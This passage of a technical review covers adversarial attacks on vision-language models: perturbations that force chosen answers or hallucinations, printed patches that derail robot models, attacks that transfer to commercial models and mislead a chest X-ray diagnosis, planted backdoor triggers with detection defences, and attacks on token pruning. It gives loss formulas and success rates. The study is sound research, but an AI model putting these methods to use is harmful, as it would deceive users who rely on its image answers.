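The missing measurement would be easy to make with an open model. An experimenter could compare the probabilities the model assigns to object words in descriptions of clean and attacked photos, separately for true and false objects. If the false words had unusually low probabilities under attack, an operator could use this to flag suspicious images. This check would fail if the false words were as probable as the true ones.

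### Replication

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published independent replication of the attack, nor any published test of it on models from 2025 or 2026. One reason may be that the code has to be requested. Later work has tested other attacks. *PA-Attack* (2026) includes a hallucination test based on POPE, but the sink attack is not among the three methods it uses for comparison. *Attention Hijacking*, by the other team named Wang and colleagues, induced hallucinations with its own method.

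The results for the four open models are therefore weak evidence about current ones. Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 have open weights, so anyone with the hardware could run the attack on them, but both differ from LLaVA-1.5 in ways that might change the outcome. Qwen3-VL adds extra image features inside the language model, which gives a perturbation more ways to affect the answer. Most layers in Gemma 4 have a short attention window, so a response sink would stop directly influencing the answer in those layers once it fell outside the window.

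## Attacks that make the image outweigh the question

The sink attack doesn't control what false content the model produces. An attacker who wants a particular false sentence can optimise the image for it, but usually can't know which question the user will ask. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, asked whether a single altered image could mislead a model whatever the prompt. With a budget of 16/255, they tried to make OpenFlamingo-9B, an open VLM, answer "unknown" to every prompt. An image optimised with one prompt succeeded in 22% of tests, and one optimised with ten prompts in 62%. Using more than ten prompts helped little.

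Their own method, CroPA, reached 74% by altering the prompts as well as the image during optimisation. It shifts the vectors of the prompt's tokens to make "unknown" a less likely answer, while adjusting the image to produce that answer anyway. The attacker then keeps only the image. Success ranged from 98% for questions about the photo to 34% for captions. Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, confirmed that CroPA beats the simpler methods, but running it on 50 images took more than six hours on a large GPU.

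In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang and colleagues added a loss that makes the answer's tokens attend more to the image and less to the question. Their images work with most new questions, even ones unrelated to the photo. The attack produces falsehoods while raising attention to the image, whereas the sink attack was meant to lower it.

### VMA, an attack on the output alone

One of the attacks they used for comparison is VMA (Vision-language model Manipulation Attack), which Wang, Wang and colleagues presented in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025). VMA searches within the budget for the image that gives a chosen answer the highest probability, without targeting the model's attention.

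The VMA team first tried projected gradient descent on LLaVA, but could not get the exact sentences they wanted. They made two changes. The first was to use Adam, a common optimiser that keeps running averages of each gradient and its square, which smooths the updates and gives every pixel its own step size. The second was to replace clipping with a smooth function:

pixel value = lower limit + σ(z) × (upper limit − lower limit)

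Here σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number z into one between 0 and 1. The attack adjusts z instead of the pixel, so the pixel always stays within the budget. For example, if a red value must stay between 112 and 128, z = 0 gives 120 and z = 2 gives 126.1.

VMA produced the attacker's chosen output in about 90% of cases across four open models. In a test based on POPE, each model had to say whether a photo contained an object that was in fact there. The models wrongly said no in at most 6.7% of cases on clean images, and in at least 98.97% on images altered within a budget of only 4/255.

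That test paired each image only with the question it was made for. The team also reports strong transfer between questions on the same topic, but supports this with only a handful of examples. In one, LLaVA answered "Joe Biden" both when asked who won the 2024 US presidential election and when asked who was president in 2025. These are general-knowledge questions, so they don't show whether one image can distort a range of answers about the photo.

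### What changes when the attack fails

Wang and colleagues optimised images for InternVL-2.5-8B using only a target sentence, then paired them with new questions and tracked the attention of the first eight answer tokens. During optimisation, these tokens attended more to the image and less to the text in a few heads of the middle layers, while most heads hardly changed. This image-dominant pattern persisted when a new question still produced the target sentence, but broke down when the model answered normally.

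The team illustrates this with one layer and two new questions, and doesn't report how often it holds. It is also unclear whether losing the pattern causes the attack to fail. In a failed attack the model writes different words, so the comparison is between the attention of different tokens. The lost pattern could be a result of the failure, since a model that has begun to answer the user's question would naturally attend to that question.

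### The two losses

Attention Hijacking tests the idea by optimising for the pattern directly. Its first loss is the usual one for a target sentence y₁, y₂, …:

L_text = −Σₜ ln P(yₜ | x + δ, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The attack uses teacher forcing, so one pass scores the whole sentence. If the two tokens in a target have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is 0.69 + 2.30 = 2.99.

The second loss compares two averages for each target token in each chosen head. One is the mean attention weight on an image token, Ā_img, and the other is the mean weight on a question token, Ā_txt:

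L_attention = Σ max(0, 1.5 − Ā_img / (Ā_txt + τ))²

The tiny constant τ prevents division by zero. The sum covers a random 40% of the heads in every layer, and these heads stay the same throughout the attack. The penalty disappears once an average image token receives 1.5 times as much attention as an average question token. The attack adds the two losses with equal weight.

The table works through three invented cases with 256 image tokens and 20 question tokens, ignoring τ.

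| Case | Ā_img | Ā_txt | Ratio | Penalty | Image's total attention | Question's total attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 1.69 | 0.512 | 0.200 |
| After the attack | 0.003 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.768 | 0.040 |
| Most attention on a text sink | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.004 |

In the first case, the image already receives more than half of all attention because it has so many tokens. "Image-dominant" therefore refers to attention per token, and text normally receives more by that measure. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Seeing but Not Believing* that text tokens received more attention per token than image tokens in every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

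The last case also has no penalty, although the image gets under 8% of the attention and 92% goes to tokens outside the image and the question. The loss controls only the balance between image and question, so it doesn't control the total attention on the image.

Suppressing the question may matter more than boosting the image. Wang and colleagues support this with a rough derivation based on the margin, which is the next target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The model keeps writing the target as long as the margin is positive. Under their assumptions, a new question can shift the margin by at most a constant times the total attention on the question. That limit falls by four fifths from the first case to the second.

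The order of the tokens also helps the attacker. The image usually comes before the question, so its keys and values are the same whatever the user asks, and an answer based only on the image tokens would hardly vary with the question. But the derivation leaves out an indirect route. The question can also influence later tokens, which the answer can draw on.

### Results on new questions

The main test used 100 harmless image-question pairs. The team tried each attacked image with its original question, five rewordings and five questions borrowed from other photos. The five target answers ranged from "None." to a 17-word refusal, and only an exact match counted as a success. The perturbation budget was 16/255. The table gives the success rate on the original question, then on unrelated ones. MIM is projected gradient descent with momentum.

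| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL-2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 0.692 / 0.238 | 0.928 / 0.035 | 0.268 / 0.016 |
| MIM | 0.680 / 0.158 | 0.964 / 0.009 | 0.216 / 0.026 |
| VMA | 0.988 / 0.086 | 0.944 / 0.001 | 0.856 / 0.003 |
| Attention Hijacking | 0.980 / 0.674 | 0.978 / 0.957 | 0.880 / 0.662 |

VMA matches Attention Hijacking on the original question but almost always fails on unrelated ones. Its careful optimisation seems to fit the image to one question. CroPA addresses the same problem and would have been a more informative comparison, but the team did not include it.

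Attention Hijacking can also force much stranger outputs, such as lists of random words ("apple chair river happy …"). It succeeded on more than 90% of original questions for lists of up to 60 words, but less often for longer lists.

None of the five targets in the main test describes a scene, so these rates measure control over the wording, not false description. In one published example, the photo shows a hand holding a cigarette packet, and the unrelated question asks what emotion the child's face conveys. With the images from the three other attacks, InternVL-2.5 described a child full of curiosity and wonder. The scoring counts these answers as failed attacks, although the photo shows no child. The answers are so alike that the misleading question, rather than the perturbation, probably caused the error. With the Attention Hijacking image, the model wrote "Sorry, I cannot assist with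 it", which counts as a successful attack but is arguably less misleading.

### Denying everything in the photo

A second test measures something closer to hallucination. The team took 100 POPE images with six questions each, optimised each image with one question to produce the answer "No, there is nothing in the image", and tested it on the other five. With perturbations limited to 16/255, GPT-4o-mini graded 95.6% of the answers to new questions as wrong, compared with 22% for clean images, 26.8% for VMA, 36.4% for MIM and 39.6% for projected gradient descent.

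The 95.6% is the share of wrong answers, not the share that repeated the target sentence, "there is nothing in the image". It also depends on how the judge scored that sentence. Half of POPE's questions ask about absent objects, so the correct answer to them is "no". If the model denied every object and the judge scored only the denial, about half of the answers would be wrong. The judge must usually have marked the target sentence wrong even when the object was absent, unless the sample contained unusually few absent objects. That is a reasonable way to score the sentence, but the result isn't comparable with ordinary POPE accuracy.

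### How much the attention loss contributes

The best evidence that the attention loss helps is an ablation on InternVL-2.5 with one target sentence. The full attack succeeded on 99.6% of unrelated questions, but only 14.0% without the attention loss. On reworded questions, removing it lowered success only from 99.6% to 90.7%, so the attention loss matters mainly when the new question is very different from the original.

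The attack also shrinks the step size as it runs and optimises each image with two extra rewordings of the question. Success on unrelated questions was 0.747 without the shrinking steps and 0.960 without the rewordings. Giving projected gradient descent the same rewordings raised its success only from 0.012 to 0.122, so the rewordings can't explain the attack's advantage.

The form of the loss matters a great deal, as three alternatives show:

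| Attention loss | Success on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Ratio with a threshold of 1.5 | 0.996 |
| Ratio with no threshold | 0.933 |
| Difference of at least 0.02 between the averages | 0.730 |
| All attention on the image, spread evenly | 0.200 |
| No attention loss | 0.140 |

The target difference of 0.02 is usually unreachable. Attention weights sum to 1, so the average weight over 256 image tokens can't exceed 0.004, and it is always below 0.02 for images with more than 50 tokens. The loss still helps, even though it never switches off.

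The loss that requires the most attention to the image barely improves the attack. Perhaps no small perturbation can spread attention evenly over hundreds of tokens, and trying to do so interferes with producing the target sentence. The paper doesn't report the attention this loss produced. Either way, optimizing for more attention to the image is not enough to make the attack transfer.

The ablation also can't fully separate attention from content. Each version of the loss produces a different image, and the images' tokens differ in both the attention they receive and the information they carry. A stricter test would take an image that fails on a new question and impose the image-dominant attention pattern inside the model. If only that pattern was missing, the model should then produce the target sentence.

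### Other models and processed images

The attack needs the target model's weights. The team optimised images on InternVL-2.5 and tried them on Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL. They describe the transfer as weak but give no figures. They suggest it is weak because the induced attention pattern is specific to one model's layers and heads. That can't be the whole reason, because the attacks without an attention loss also transferred poorly. The VMA team reports the same limitation. CroPA's success was near zero between very different models and about 10% between the closely related BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP.

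The sink attack transferred much better between models with similar encoders, but it only had to cause some error, which is much easier than producing an exact sentence. An attacker using Attention Hijacking no longer needs to guess the question, but still needs to know which open-weight model a service runs.

Ordinary image processing weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. Success on unrelated questions fell from 0.996 to 0.740 after cropping, 0.704 after rotation, 0.700 after added noise and 0.620 after JPEG compression. These four rates average 0.691, and the paper's figure of 0.752 is the average only if the unprocessed images are included. A smaller perturbation budget of 4/255 had a similar effect, with a success rate of 0.736.

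### Attention to the image and truth

The answer "there is nothing in the image" depends on the pixels but not on what they show, so, like "woman" in the breakfast photo, it isn't grounded. It may draw heavily on the image tokens, but the perturbation has changed what those tokens contain.

Some of VMA's examples suggest what the new content was. Given a photo of an airplane, Phi-3 denied that there was one and added that the image showed a drone. Qwen2-VL mentioned a digital display with abstract patterns, and DeepSeek-VL mentioned a distorted, pixelated surface. These additions differ between models, so they were probably not part of the target. The models seem to have been describing their corrupted image tokens.

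A high share of attention on the image is better evidence of which source the answer follows. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) gave four open VLMs photos along with documents that contradicted them. In every model, answers that followed the document tended to come with less attention to the image. The share of attention predicted which source the answer followed with an AUC of 69% to 77%, though they treat this only as a correlation. The photo was the truthful source in that test, so following it was correct. Following an adversarial image is incorrect, because the false content is in the image tokens.

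Even without an attack, models also make mistakes while attending to the right place. Liu and colleagues used photos in which people had marked the region that answers each question. The deeper layers attended more to that region than to the rest of the image, even when the model's answer was wrong. This agrees with *HaloProbe*'s finding that average attention to the image is a poor indicator of whether a word in a caption is true. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) describes a model that attended only to a chair while answering "No" when asked whether there was one. In that analysis, attention seemed perfect in 15% of failures and was scattered in 22% of correct answers.

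Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, measured how concentrated the attention was in 3,090 examples. Two measures of concentration had almost no correlation with whether the answer was correct (0.001 and −0.012). Pooling tasks as different as counting and object recognition could hide a relationship within one of them, but simple attention features explained at most 8% of the variation in any single model. A classifier using attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 did better, with an AUC of 72.5%, while one using a single hidden state reached 95.6%.

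The same study found that attention still matters for the answer. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Masking any 30% of a photo would probably lower accuracy somewhat, but the result fits the other evidence that a model needs information from the patches it attends to and can still answer wrongly when it has that information.

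## Attacks on image regions and on the visual encoder

An attacker who can put something in front of a camera but can't edit the photo can use an adversarial patch, a small printed pattern with no limit on its pixel values. The patch covers only part of the scene. To cause errors about the rest, it must affect tokens outside its own area, which it can do through attention. Other attacks change the whole image slightly and target the visual encoder or the projector, so that the image tokens describe a different scene. Most of these have no attention term in their loss, so they are a useful comparison for the attacks that do.

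### Patches that attract attention

Attention-Fool (Lovisotto et al., 2022) was an early patch attack on the attention mechanism. It targeted image classifiers and object detectors that use the same kind of attention as a VLM. The attack raises the pre-softmax attention scores from other tokens to one token inside the patch, drawing attention away from the rest of the image. Patches covering 0.5% of an image cut the accuracy of some classifiers to zero.

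Later work applied patches to vision-language-action models, which are VLMs that read a camera image and an instruction and output movement commands for a robot. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, optimised a patch of 50×50 pixels, about 5% of a typical camera frame. One term of their loss rewards changes in the cosine similarity between the image tokens and the words of the instruction, and the other pushes each image token away from its value without the patch. Neither term uses attention. The attacker needs the weights of the encoders but not of the language model.

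OpenVLA, an open robot model, failed on average 25% of simulated tasks without a patch, 47% with a patch of random noise and 100% with the optimised patch. Attention maps for a few words of the instruction show that, without a patch, these words attended to the robot's arm and other prominent objects. With the optimised patch, most of this attention moved to the patch in both the first and the last layer, although the loss did not reward this. Random noise left the maps largely unchanged but nearly doubled the failure rate, so a patch can also cause failures without capturing attention.

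Two details suggest that the content of the image tokens matters as well. First, the loss averages over all of OpenVLA's 256 or so image tokens, but the patch overlaps at most 25 of them. A patch that does well on this loss must also change tokens outside its area, which it can do inside the encoder, before the tokens reach the language model. Second, the optimised patches look like a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suggest that the encoder has overfitted to arms because one appears in every training image. The words may then attend to the patch because its tokens resemble those of an arm.

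Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, did put attention into the loss. Their attacker sees only the first frames of a task and must design one fixed patch for the rest. The attack puts a patch of 42×42 pixels where the words of the instruction attend most. For each noun, it then finds the centre of that noun's attention on the image with and without the patch, and rewards the distance between the two:

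L_sem = −Σ [(x′ − x)² + (y′ − y)²]

The sum covers all nouns and frames. If the centre for "bowl" moves from column 4, row 5 of the token grid to column 10, row 9, the loss falls by 36 + 16 = 52. The centre is a weighted average of positions, so it can shift far even if the bowl keeps some of its attention. If half of the attention stays on the bowl and half moves 12 columns away, the centre moves by about six columns. A second loss steers the robot's arm towards sharp turns.

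The table gives the percentage of failed tasks when the attacker has seen 30 frames.

| Task group | Full attack | Without the attention loss | Without the movement loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 73.8 | 60.8 | 63.6 |
| Object | 90.7 | 78.9 | 72.1 |
| Goal | 72.8 | 58.5 | 59.4 |
| Long | 86.6 | 58.5 | 73.0 |
| Average | 81.0 | 64.2 | 67.0 |

The attention loss adds 17 points on average. In Hume, a robot model with a different design, it adds 10. The benefit is less consistent when the attacker has seen only ten frames, and on the Goal tasks the attack on OpenVLA did slightly better without the attention loss (49.2%) than with it (47.0%). Wang and colleagues describe the shift in attention as an "operational proxy" for a change in grounding, not as a causal explanation of the model's decisions. This caution is justified because the patch also changes the image tokens.

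Different test conditions alone can explain the gap between the 100% and the 81%, so it does not show that an attack works better without an attention loss. Xu's team optimised its patch for up to 50,000 steps on many scenes, while Wang's used 50 steps on the opening frames of a task. Both teams also tested UADA, an older attack on the robot's commands, which caused 97% of tasks to fail in Xu's tests and 59% in Wang's.

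Wang's team also printed a patch 18 cm wide and stood it in view of a real robot's camera. The robot's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. They didn't test a printed sheet of random noise, which would have shown how much of the drop any unfamiliar object in the workspace would cause.

### Changing what the image tokens describe

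The simplest attack on the encoder copies the features of another picture. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, start from a source image and a target image and run both through the encoder. They then adjust the source image to reduce the mean squared difference between the two sets of features:

L = MSE(h_adv, h_target)

Here h_adv and h_target are the encoder's outputs for the altered image and the target image. The optimisation doesn't use the language model, which saves a lot of computation because the encoder holds only 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four VLMs tested. Optimising an image this way for Qwen2.5-VL took about 100 seconds, while optimising through the whole model ran for over 20 minutes without success.

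In the main example, Granite-Vision described a photo of a military tank as an ambulance, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 of the full pixel range (about 13/255). This result isn't typical. When the team paired 1,000 random photos with random targets at the same budget, the model's description matched the target in 41% of cases for Granite-Vision, 26% for FastVLM, 9% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling the budget raised Granite-Vision's rate only to 46% and left Phi-3.5-Vision's at about 2%.

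Making a description wrong in any way was much easier than steering it towards a target. When Zini and colleagues only pushed the features away from the original, the meaning of at least 93% of descriptions changed in every model. A small language model judged this by comparing the descriptions from before and after the attack. The team didn't test random noise, so it's unclear how often the judge would report a change after a harmless alteration.

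If an attack copies a whole scene, a user who asks several questions may notice that the answers don't fit the image. In *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) try to change one fact and leave the rest alone. They use the Q-Former, a type of projector in which 32 learned queries gather information from the image through attention. Each query produces one output vector, and in models such as BLIP-2 these vectors become the image tokens. Different outputs can capture different aspects of a scene.

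Their attack, IPGA, changes the image so that the query outputs match a false text, such as one that gives the wrong colour. An extended version, IPGA-R, picks the three outputs closest to the false text and adds a penalty for changes to the other 29:

L_res = Σ ‖q_adv − q_clean‖²

In one example, the attack was meant to turn a brown house red. It doubled the cosine similarity between "red" and the closest query output from 0.18 to 0.36, while the similarity for "snowsuit", which a boy in the photo is wearing, stayed about the same. The query output for "red" attended to the house, and the one for "snowsuit" attended to the boy's clothing. Cao and colleagues show only similarity scores and attention maps for this case, not a description in which a VLM calls the house red. But the maps show that an attack can change what the tokens convey about an object while attention stays on that object.

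The larger test used 1,065 photos, each with one question to attack and one about another part of the scene. All five VLMs had answered both questions correctly for the clean photo. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, IPGA-R produced the chosen false answer in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. It also made the model answer the unrelated question incorrectly in 14% to 26% of cases. Because of its penalty on the other 29 outputs, IPGA-R preserved one to six percentage points more of the unrelated answers than IPGA alone.

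IPGA-R also works on LLaVA, which has no Q-Former, so the attack images don't depend on the target having the same kind of projector as the surrogate. But in these tests the surrogate used the same visual encoder as each target, so an attacker would still have to know or guess the target's encoder.

### Hiding an object

Some attacks are meant to stop a model from mentioning something, such as a person whose privacy the user wants to protect. When an attacker removes the visual evidence for an object, the model often describes something else in its place instead of leaving it out. Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, argue that this happens because removing the object's features leaves a gap in the image representation, which the language model fills with something plausible.

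The paper that introduced BCR compares it with VIP, an earlier method of hiding an object. VIP suppresses the attention and values of the object's tokens in the encoder's early layers. BCR keeps these tokens but makes them look like background. Its loss matches the mean and spread of the object's features to those of the surroundings, and pulls each feature towards a weighted average of background features. It also penalises changes to the background.

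In one photo of a person near pigeons and a park bench, both methods removed the person from InstructBLIP's caption. With VIP, the model described the scene as an abstract painting and mentioned a fire hydrant, while with BCR it still mentioned the pigeons and the bench. In an underwater scene, VIP made the model describe fireworks. BCR made it report a sea urchin in place of the hidden object, which is also false but less conspicuous.

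On COCO photos, VIP hid the object in 80% to 88% of cases and BCR in 89% to 95%. The captions named only 42% to 48% of the original objects under VIP, compared with 77% to 82% under BCR. The reported hallucination rates were 52% to 58% for VIP and 18% to 23% for BCR.

These hallucination rates add little to the figures for preserved objects. In 23 of the 24 attacked conditions, the two numbers add up to exactly 100%, although their definitions don't imply this. For example, a caption that leaves out the hidden object and adds nothing would preserve less than 100% of the objects but have a hallucination rate of zero. It's safer to treat the two as a single measure of how much the caption changed.

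The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of filling the gap. BCR protects the background, and Guesmi and Shafique found that removing that part of the loss made it preserve fewer objects. VIP's images were also visibly more distorted, with a structural similarity to the original of 0.65 to 0.80, against 0.94 to 0.96 for BCR. The pigeons may have survived because BCR protected their tokens, rather than because it filled the space where the person had been. Adding the same background penalty to VIP would be a fairer test.

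Still, the fire hydrant and the fireworks show that a model made to ignore a region can still produce text about that region. Both methods also used a perturbation budget of 0.2 (51/255), far larger than in most of the attacks above. Both needed the model's weights.

### Transfer to commercial models

An attacker who can't see a commercial model's weights might use a surrogate model's attention map to decide which parts of the image to change. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that such maps are poor guides. They compared the 20% of patches with the most attention in LLaVA with the top 20% in CLIP ViT-L/14, the type of encoder LLaVA uses. The overlap, measured as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.112. Two random sets of this size would give 0.111, since they would share 4% of the image and together cover 36%.

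They had more success with a map that depends on a caption. For each patch i, it computes

sᵢ = aᵢ × (vᵢ · g)

where aᵢ is the attention weight that CLIP's summary token gives the patch, vᵢ is the patch's value vector, and g is the gradient of the similarity between image and caption. A patch scores highly only if it both receives attention and contributes content that fits the caption. The overlap with LLaVA's attention map rose to 0.223, which means that the two shared about 36% of their top patches instead of the 20% expected by chance.

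The resulting attack, GDA, allows larger pixel changes where this map is high. Its loss pushes the encoder's features away from the caption and the original image, with extra weight on patches that match each noun phrase. On open models, GDA caused 55% of LLaVA's captions, 39% of Qwen2.5-VL's and 41% of InternVL3's not to match the photo. With the same loss but an equal limit for every pixel, the rates were 49%, 31% and 35%.

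GDA achieves this gain of six to eight points with a budget of 8/255 averaged over the image, while the attacks it competes with can't change any pixel by more than 8/255. If the object fills a quarter of the photo and the map is uniform over it, every pixel gets a base limit of 1.6/255, and the remaining budget raises the object's limit to 27.2/255. (The reported results match a run with a higher base, where the object's limit would be 22.4/255.) To show that the choice of region matters, the team would need to give a random region of the same size the same large budget.

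To attack commercial models, Zhang and colleagues optimised each image on three CLIP encoders at once, applying random changes such as resizing as they did so. They used both techniques for VT-Attack and the other two rival attacks, which also target encoder features. The table shows the percentage of captions that a judge model rated a poor fit for the clean photo.

| Target | GDA | VT-Attack | Two other encoder attacks |
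|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 63.7 | 53.3 and 59.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 64.3 | 45.7 and 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.8 | 58.5 | 36.9 and 45.6 |

With a single surrogate and no random variation, GDA succeeded only 16.6% of the time on GPT-4o and 12.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. So the extra surrogates and variation matter far more than the choice of region. The success rates also lack a baseline, because the paper doesn't report how often the judge rejected captions of clean photos.

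GDA's advantage over rival attacks nearly disappeared on questions about text in photos. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 19% on clean photos to 43% under GDA, compared with 41% under the best rival. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two tied at 38%. A possible reason is that a map built from a one-sentence caption would highlight the main object, which may not be where the text is.

Transfer is much harder when the attacker wants a specific false answer. IPGA-R produced the chosen answer in 16.6% of cases on GPT-4 and 8.2% on Gemini 2.5, while both models still answered about 93% of the unrelated questions correctly. In one successful attack, GPT-4 mistook a cat for a dog but correctly identified the laptop it was watching.

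The GDA experiments also included a test in which GPT-4.1 was asked for a diagnosis, a confidence level and findings for each of 100 chest X-rays. Under attack, its diagnosis was wrong for 61 of them, though some of these may have been wrong without the attack. GPT-4.1 had correctly diagnosed one clean image as lung opacity with high confidence. For the attacked version, it diagnosed COVID-19, again with high confidence, and listed findings consistent with that diagnosis. The stated confidence would therefore not have alerted a user to the error.

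### Attacks with and without an attention term

The main attacks in this section compare as follows. Their tests differ too much for the success rates to form a ranking.

| Attack | Attention in the loss | Size of the change | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' patch | No | 5% of the frame | Encoder weights | 100% of tasks failed |
| Wang and colleagues' patch | Yes | About 3.5% of the frame | The model's attention maps and gradients | 81% failed, or 64% without the attention loss |
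| Copying features (Zini and colleagues) | No | 13/255 | Encoder weights | 2–41% matched the target |
| IPGA-R | No | 8/255 | A surrogate with the same encoder | 52–86% gave the chosen answer |
| GDA | No, but attention helps to set the budget | 8/255 on average | A public CLIP model | 39–55% of captions failed on three open models |
| VIP | Yes | 51/255 | Full weights | Object hidden in 80–98% of cases |
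| BCR | No | 51/255 | Full weights | Object hidden in 89–98% of cases |

An attack can make a model produce false statements without using an attention term. BCR hides objects at least as reliably as VIP in most conditions, and IPGA-R changes an answer about an object without drawing attention away from that object. When attention does shift, as with Xu's patch, the changed tokens may be the cause.

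An attention term can still make an attack stronger. It helped Wang's team when they had only a few frames, and Attention Hijacking needed one to make its images work with unrelated questions. The attacker lacked the later frames in the first case and the user's question in the second, and the attention term made the image less dependent on the missing information. Attention is therefore useful for particular purposes, although corrupted tokens are often enough to produce a false description.

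Transfer results also suggest that targeting features works better than targeting attention. The attacks with the best results on commercial models all target features. A surrogate's attention map matched LLaVA's no better than chance, and Attention Hijacking transferred weakly even between open models. No team has run the same attack with and without an attention loss on a commercial model, so the effect of the loss can't be separated from differences in the attacks' goals and surrogates.

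A researcher could separate the two causes in an open model by recording its attention weights on the clean image and making it reuse them on the attacked image. The words would then draw on the same positions as before but receive the corrupted content. If the model still called the tank an ambulance, the change in attention would be a side effect of the attack rather than the cause of the error. The reverse test would combine clean image tokens with the attention weights from the attacked run.

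### Triggers planted in training

An attacker who can influence a model's training can use a backdoor attack, which doesn't require optimising each image. They add training examples that pair a trigger, such as a small pattern, with an output they have chosen. The trained model behaves normally unless the input contains the trigger.

These triggers often capture attention. CleanSight, a defence, looks for them by comparing how much attention the language model gives to the image and to the text, then removes the image tokens with the most attention. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, tested CleanSight on LLaVA-1.5-7B with six published backdoors. Each backdoor produced the attacker's output for at least 98.5% of triggered COCO photos. CleanSight told triggered images from clean ones with an AUC of 99% or 100% for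 four of the backdoors, 85% for TrojVLM and 89% for VLOOD.

EntropyScan, which checks how the model's attention spreads over the image, did little better than guessing on TrojVLM and VLOOD (55% and 57%). A method that instead checks whether the output stays the same when the image changes detected both with an AUC of 100%. Their triggers controlled the output as reliably as the others did but shifted attention less, so a strong shift in attention is common in backdoored models but not necessary for a backdoor to work.

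CleanSight's second step, which removes the tokens that receive the most attention, can't show whether the attention a trigger captures makes the backdoor work. It deletes the trigger's content along with its attention, so the attacker's output would disappear either way.

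## Attacks on systems that discard image tokens by attention

Some systems speed up a VLM by deleting most of its image tokens, and many use attention weights to choose which ones to keep. A small change in attention can then remove part of the image from the language model's input. In the attacks described so far, attention and the content of the image tokens changed together, so it was hard to tell which caused the errors. In these systems, researchers can hold the content fixed and change only which tokens are kept.

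### How pruning works

With full attention, doubling the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens. Image tokens often make up most of the input. Mini-Gemini-HD produces 2,880 tokens for a high-definition image, according to *Don't Just Chase "Highlighted Tokens" in MLLMs* (2025). The video model LongVA turns 128 frames into over 18,000 tokens, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*.

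*An AI4AI Framework for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) sorts pruning methods into those that keep important tokens, those that merge similar ones and those that keep a varied set. FastV belongs to the first group. *Rescuing Your Pruning* (2026) describes how FastV ranks the image tokens after the language model's second layer by the attention they receive from the last text token, then deletes the lower half. Operators can set it to delete more.

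VisionZip prunes image tokens before they reach the language model. In LLaVA, it ranks patches by the attention they receive from the encoder's class token, an extra token that summarises the image. It keeps the top patches and merges the rest into a few averages. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept 54 patches and formed 10 merged tokens, for a total of 64.

*Why and When Visual Token Pruning Fails?* (2026) notes that pruning can lower accuracy even without an attacker, especially on small details. When Li and colleagues used VisionZip to cut LLaVA-1.5 to 64 image tokens, its accuracy on POPE fell only from 84.6% to 79.6%. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photos, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. Ranking tokens by attention also favours image sinks, which may contribute little to the answer.

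It is unclear how many commercial services prune image tokens by attention. *Less Is More* cites DeepSeek-V3.2 as a practical example, but that is a text model, and it selects tokens again for each query instead of deleting them permanently. Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 compress images, but they merge neighbouring patches by position, which an attacker can't influence. The attacks below therefore matter mainly where an operator has added a pruning method.

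### How a small change can remove an object

Suppose a system keeps 64 of 576 image tokens, and a bicycle covers 20 of the 576. The table shows invented shares of the attention on the image before and after an attack.

| Tokens | Number | Share per token before | Rank before | Share per token after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | 44 | 0.0078 | 1–44 | 0.0078 | 1–44 |
| Bicycle | 20 | 0.0030 | 45–64 | 0.0028 | 65–84 |
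| Wall behind it | 20 | 0.0028 | 65–84 | 0.0030 | 45–64 |
| Everything else | 492 | 0.0011 | 85–576 | 0.0011 | 85–576 |

The attack lowers the bicycle's total share of attention from 6.0% to 5.6%, which would hardly matter without pruning. But pruning then removes all 20 of the bicycle's tokens, so no later layer can attend to them, whatever the user asks.

The bicycle in this example was already close to the cutoff, but the main subject's tokens would have to lose more than half of their attention to drop out. Deleting an object's tokens may not hide it completely, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches. VisionZip also merges discarded patches into its averages, and in FastV the text tokens can attend to the full image for two layers before any image tokens are deleted.

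### Attacking the ranking

In *Less Is More*, Zhang and colleagues first tested random noise on images from POPE. Noise lowered accuracy more when the model kept fewer tokens. They then gave the model the noisy image but made it keep the tokens that ranked highest in the clean image. Accuracy returned almost to its level on clean images. So the noise lowered accuracy mostly by changing which tokens the model kept, while the content of the tokens remained usable.

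Their attack, CAA (Compression-Aware Attack), is meant to cause errors only when pruning is on. It changes only the patches that ranked lowest in the clean image, which leaves the important patches intact for a model that reads every token. The main part of its loss compares each low-ranked token ℓ with each high-ranked token m:

L_rank = −Σ ln σ(s_ℓ − s_m)

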